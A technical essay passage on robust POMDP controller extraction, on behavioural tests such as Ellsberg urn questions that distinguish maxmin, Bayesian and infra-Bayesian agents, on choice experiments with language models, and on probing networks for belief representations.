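A policy with memory is harder to check because its actions depend on the whole history. When the policy is a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of real numbers, researchers can usually only estimate the policy's value by simulation. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by extracting a finite-state controller from the network. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes, a rule for choosing an action based on the current node and observation, and a rule for moving to the next node.

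Their environments are supra-POMDPs, which they call robust POMDPs, with an interval for each transition probability. The method repeats five steps:

1. It takes one POMDP from the set and computes a fast approximate policy for it.
2. It trains a recurrent network to imitate that policy on simulated histories.
3. It groups the network's memory states into a few clusters, which become the controller's memory nodes.
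4. It computes the controller's worst-case cost over the whole set.
5. It uses a linear program to find a POMDP in the set that is bad for this controller, and returns to step 1 with that POMDP.

Step 4 treats each pair of a state $s$ and a memory node $n$ as one state. Since the controller fixes the actions, only nature still has choices to make, and the worst-case cost satisfies

$$V(s,n) = C(s,n) + \max_{P}\sum_{s',n'}P(s',n'\mid s,n)\,V(s',n').$$

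Here $C(s,n)$ is the expected immediate cost, and the maximum runs over the distributions that the intervals allow. This is the recursion for rectangular robust MDPs without the agent's choice. With 13,000 states and nine memory nodes, it has 117,000 unknowns, which is manageable.

The table gives worst-case costs for two of the four test problems. In Aircraft, the agent must avoid another plane. The probability that the pilot responds and the probability that the other plane changes direction each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In Evade, the agent has to get past an adversary on a grid.

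| | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, from an agent that sees the state | 94.24 | 31.19 |
| Earlier method, 3 memory nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| Earlier method, 9 memory nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| Galesloot and colleagues, median of 20 runs | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| Galesloot and colleagues, best of 20 runs | 102.03 | 36.65 |

No policy can have a worst-case cost below the lower bound, so the best Aircraft controller's worst-case cost is at most about 8% above that of the best possible policy. For Evade the margin is about 18%. The computed costs are valid upper bounds, but they may slightly overstate the true worst case because the recursion lets nature choose different probabilities for the same state depending on the controller's memory.

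The earlier method did better on a third problem, Intercept, where the agent needs to gather information. The fast policies in step 1 choose actions as if the agent will see the full state after its next action, so neither they nor the network that imitates them ever acts to gather information.

If the set is a finite list of POMDPs and nature picks one at the start, the computed worst case can be exact. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) finds the worst POMDP on the list by using what the POMDPs have in common, and handles lists of over a hundred thousand. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains the network by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. On a drone problem with 3,200 POMDPs of up to 44,000 states each,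 the 2026 method's controllers had an average worst-case value of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the 2025 method. The 2025 method did better on the two smallest problems.

These guarantees apply to the controller, not the network it was extracted from. When Hudák and colleagues trained on a single POMDP, the controller usually did almost as well as the network. When they trained on lists of POMDPs, extraction sometimes lost much more performance, and in one problem the gap widened as the network improved. A version of the extracted policy with continuous memory matched the network, so the loss came from forcing the memory into a few nodes. An operator who wants the guarantees has to deploy the controller and needs a complete model of every environment in the set, which is rarely available outside planning problems like these.

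### Why one problem cannot tell the agents apart

A tester can try to distinguish a maxmin agent from a Bayesian one by changing the rewards while keeping the set of environments the same. The Bayesian's prior won't change, but the maxmin agent may behave as if its prior had. The test needs more than one problem because, by the minimax theorem, a maxmin policy is also Bayes-optimal for the least favourable prior, which depends on the rewards. Good worst-case performance isn't enough to show how an agent chooses either.

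A three-colour version of Ellsberg's urn problem takes only two questions. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) describes an urn of 15 balls, 5 of them red and the rest yellow or black in an unknown proportion. In one question, the agent bets on red or black. In the other, it makes the same choice but also wins if the ball is yellow. Suppose a winning bet pays 100 crowns if the probability of winning is known and 105 if it isn't.

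| Question | Pick | Chance of winning | Worst-case value | Value if black and yellow are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your colour wins | Red | 1/3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Your colour wins | Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 35.0 |
| Yellow or your colour wins | Red | 1/3 to 1 | 35.0 | 70.0 |
| Yellow or your colour wins | Black | 2/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A maxmin agent picks red when only the chosen colour wins, and black when yellow wins too. No Bayesian who prefers more money to less gives both answers, because picking red in the first question requires a probability of black below one-third and picking black in the second requires one above one-third. Without the extra 5 crowns, a Bayesian who thinks black and yellow equally likely would be indifferent in both questions and could give the maxmin answers by chance.

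The agent must also treat the questions as separate problems. Suppose it knows it will place both bets on the same urn. Picking black and then red earns 105 crowns on average whatever the urn contains, because the unknown chances add up to one, while picking red and then black earns only 100. A maxmin agent that plans both bets together therefore answers like the Bayesian in the last column. To test a network with memory, a tester would have to reset the memory between questions and fill the urn without regard to which question comes next.

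The same questions distinguish a maxmin agent from a minimax-regret agent, the kind environment design aims for. A minimax-regret agent would randomise, picking black with probability 0.52 in the first question and red with probability 0.55 in the second.

Testing a wider variety of problems is more reliable than testing one pair. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested human subjects' choices against the full set of expected-utility axioms. The choices were as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known. However, unknown probabilities left more room for other models, such as one that weighs the best case against the worst. Subjects also differed considerably from one another.

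### Testing how an agent updates

The urn questions involve no new evidence, so they don't test updating. The workshop problem can distinguish infra-Bayesian updating from other ways of updating a set, because an infra-Bayesian manager's choice after a red light depends on what would have happened if the light had been green.

With the original rewards, the manager overhauls the machine instead of running it at half speed. If the reward for a sound machine after a green light falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the worst-case value is 0.18 for the overhaul and 0.22 for half speed, so the manager switches to half speed. A Bayesian's choice after a red light is the same in both versions, because the green light can no longer happen.

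| Agent | Urn picks | Plan for a red light | Choice after a red light | Choice after a red light, lower green reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with an even prior | Black, red | Overhaul | Overhaul | Overhaul |
| Maxmin agent that applies Bayes' rule to each distribution | Red, black | Overhaul | Half speed | Half speed |
| Infra-Bayesian | Red, black | Overhaul | Overhaul | Half speed |

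The test assumes that the agent takes the description at face value. An agent that read the lower green reward as a hint about the machine could change its choice for that reason instead. If an agent flipped a coin for each urn question, it would give both maxmin answers by chance a quarter of the time, so a tester would need to repeat the questions many times with different wording.

### Choice tests on language models

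Recent experiments on language models cover parts of this design. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. The models nearly always preferred the known odds, a pattern called ambiguity aversion. When all the probabilities were known, the model they studied most closely, a small version of Qwen3, almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain its preference for known odds.

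A pessimistic prior could still explain the preference for known odds, unless the same model also prefers them when it bets on the opposite outcome. The preference also shifted with simulated emotions. Prompting Qwen3 to express sadness made it choose the known odds slightly more often, while adding a "sadness" vector to its internal activity made it choose them less often. Neither change would affect the choices made by a fixed maxmin rule.

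In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 six questions about preferences, including an Ellsberg problem. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. These totals combine several biases, so they don't measure ambiguity aversion alone. Telling the models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers somewhat more rational, so a test result may depend on the prompt as well as the network.

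Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examined how much an agent's choices can reveal about it. In the model, the probability of choosing an option with expected utility $U$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means choices follow expected utility more closely. Simulated data of realistic size determined $\alpha$ fairly precisely but constrained the agent's beliefs and utilities only weakly, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other.

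Helzner then applied the model to urn gambles with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This did not test for ambiguity aversion, because the model assumes expected utility. *From Insurance to Urns* also makes this distinction. A maxmin version would be harder to fit because the worst-case distribution can change abruptly as the options change, and smoothing out these jumps adds a parameter that is hard to separate from $\alpha$.

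*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models stick to a course of action. At each of 20 steps, a model can take one unit of reward and stop, or keep waiting to receive two units at the end. The model knows all the payoffs from the start, so if it waits for ten steps and then stops, it has abandoned the better option without learning anything new about the rewards. Such a test would also need unknown probabilities and an informative observation partway through to distinguish the agents in the table above.

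### Looking for a set inside the network

Adam Shai and co-authors found Bayesian beliefs inside transformers trained to predict sequences from processes with hidden states (*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, 2024). An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state. The probabilities add up to one, so with three hidden states each belief is a point in a triangle. For one of the test processes, the beliefs that can arise form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely.

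An infra-Bayesian network would need to track more than this. For each candidate environment, it needs the probabilities of the hidden states, a scale and an offset. The probabilities and scales would not distinguish it from a Bayesian with a prior over the same candidates, which also needs the hidden-state probabilities and whose updated odds carry the same information as the ratios between the scales. A Bayesian has no use for the offsets. In the workshop after a red light, lowering the green reward changes the offset for a sound machine from 0.72 to 0.18.

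To check whether the network uses the offset, experimenters would have to change the encoded offset directly and see whether the network's choice after a red light changes as predicted. Finding the offset in the network's activity would not be enough, because if the network has read the green reward, a probe may be able to compute the offset from that record even if the network never uses the offset. Mikulik and colleagues met a similar problem when they recovered beliefs from untrained networks.

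*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The policy is a function of the network's activations, so the activations must encode the model. The paper also gives an algorithm for recovering the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden and random environments.

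A set-valued version would have to recover a range of probabilities for each event, and betting prices show how it could. A Bayesian who thinks black and yellow equally likely would pay up to 33 crowns for a ticket that pays 100 crowns if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is black, and would issue one for anything above 33. A maxmin agent would pay nothing for the ticket and would want at least 67 crowns to issue one. A method that assumed a single probability would get 0 from the maxmin agent's buying price and about 0.67 from its issuing price, the two ends of the agent's interval.

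With enough different tickets, the prices determine the whole credal set $\Psi$, because a closed convex set contains exactly the distributions that respect all of its lower expectations:

$$\Psi = \big\{P : \mathbb{E}_P[f] \ge \underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] \text{ for every reward } f\big\}.$$

This solves the identifiability problem only in principle. Twenty binary observations can form about a million sequences, and a reward can assign a different number to each. The tester also has to assume that the agent treats every ticket as a separate problem and uses the same set each time.

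The belief-state experiment compares a network's activity with one Bayesian belief at a time, and the 2025 theorem recovers a single world model, so neither establishes a set-valued representation. Researchers could first train a recurrent network to imitate Aryal and colleagues' program. The program is an exact agent that stores its a-measures explicitly, so they could check a probe's results against it. If the probe couldn't find the offsets in that network, its failure to find them in a large language model would be very weak evidence that they were absent.
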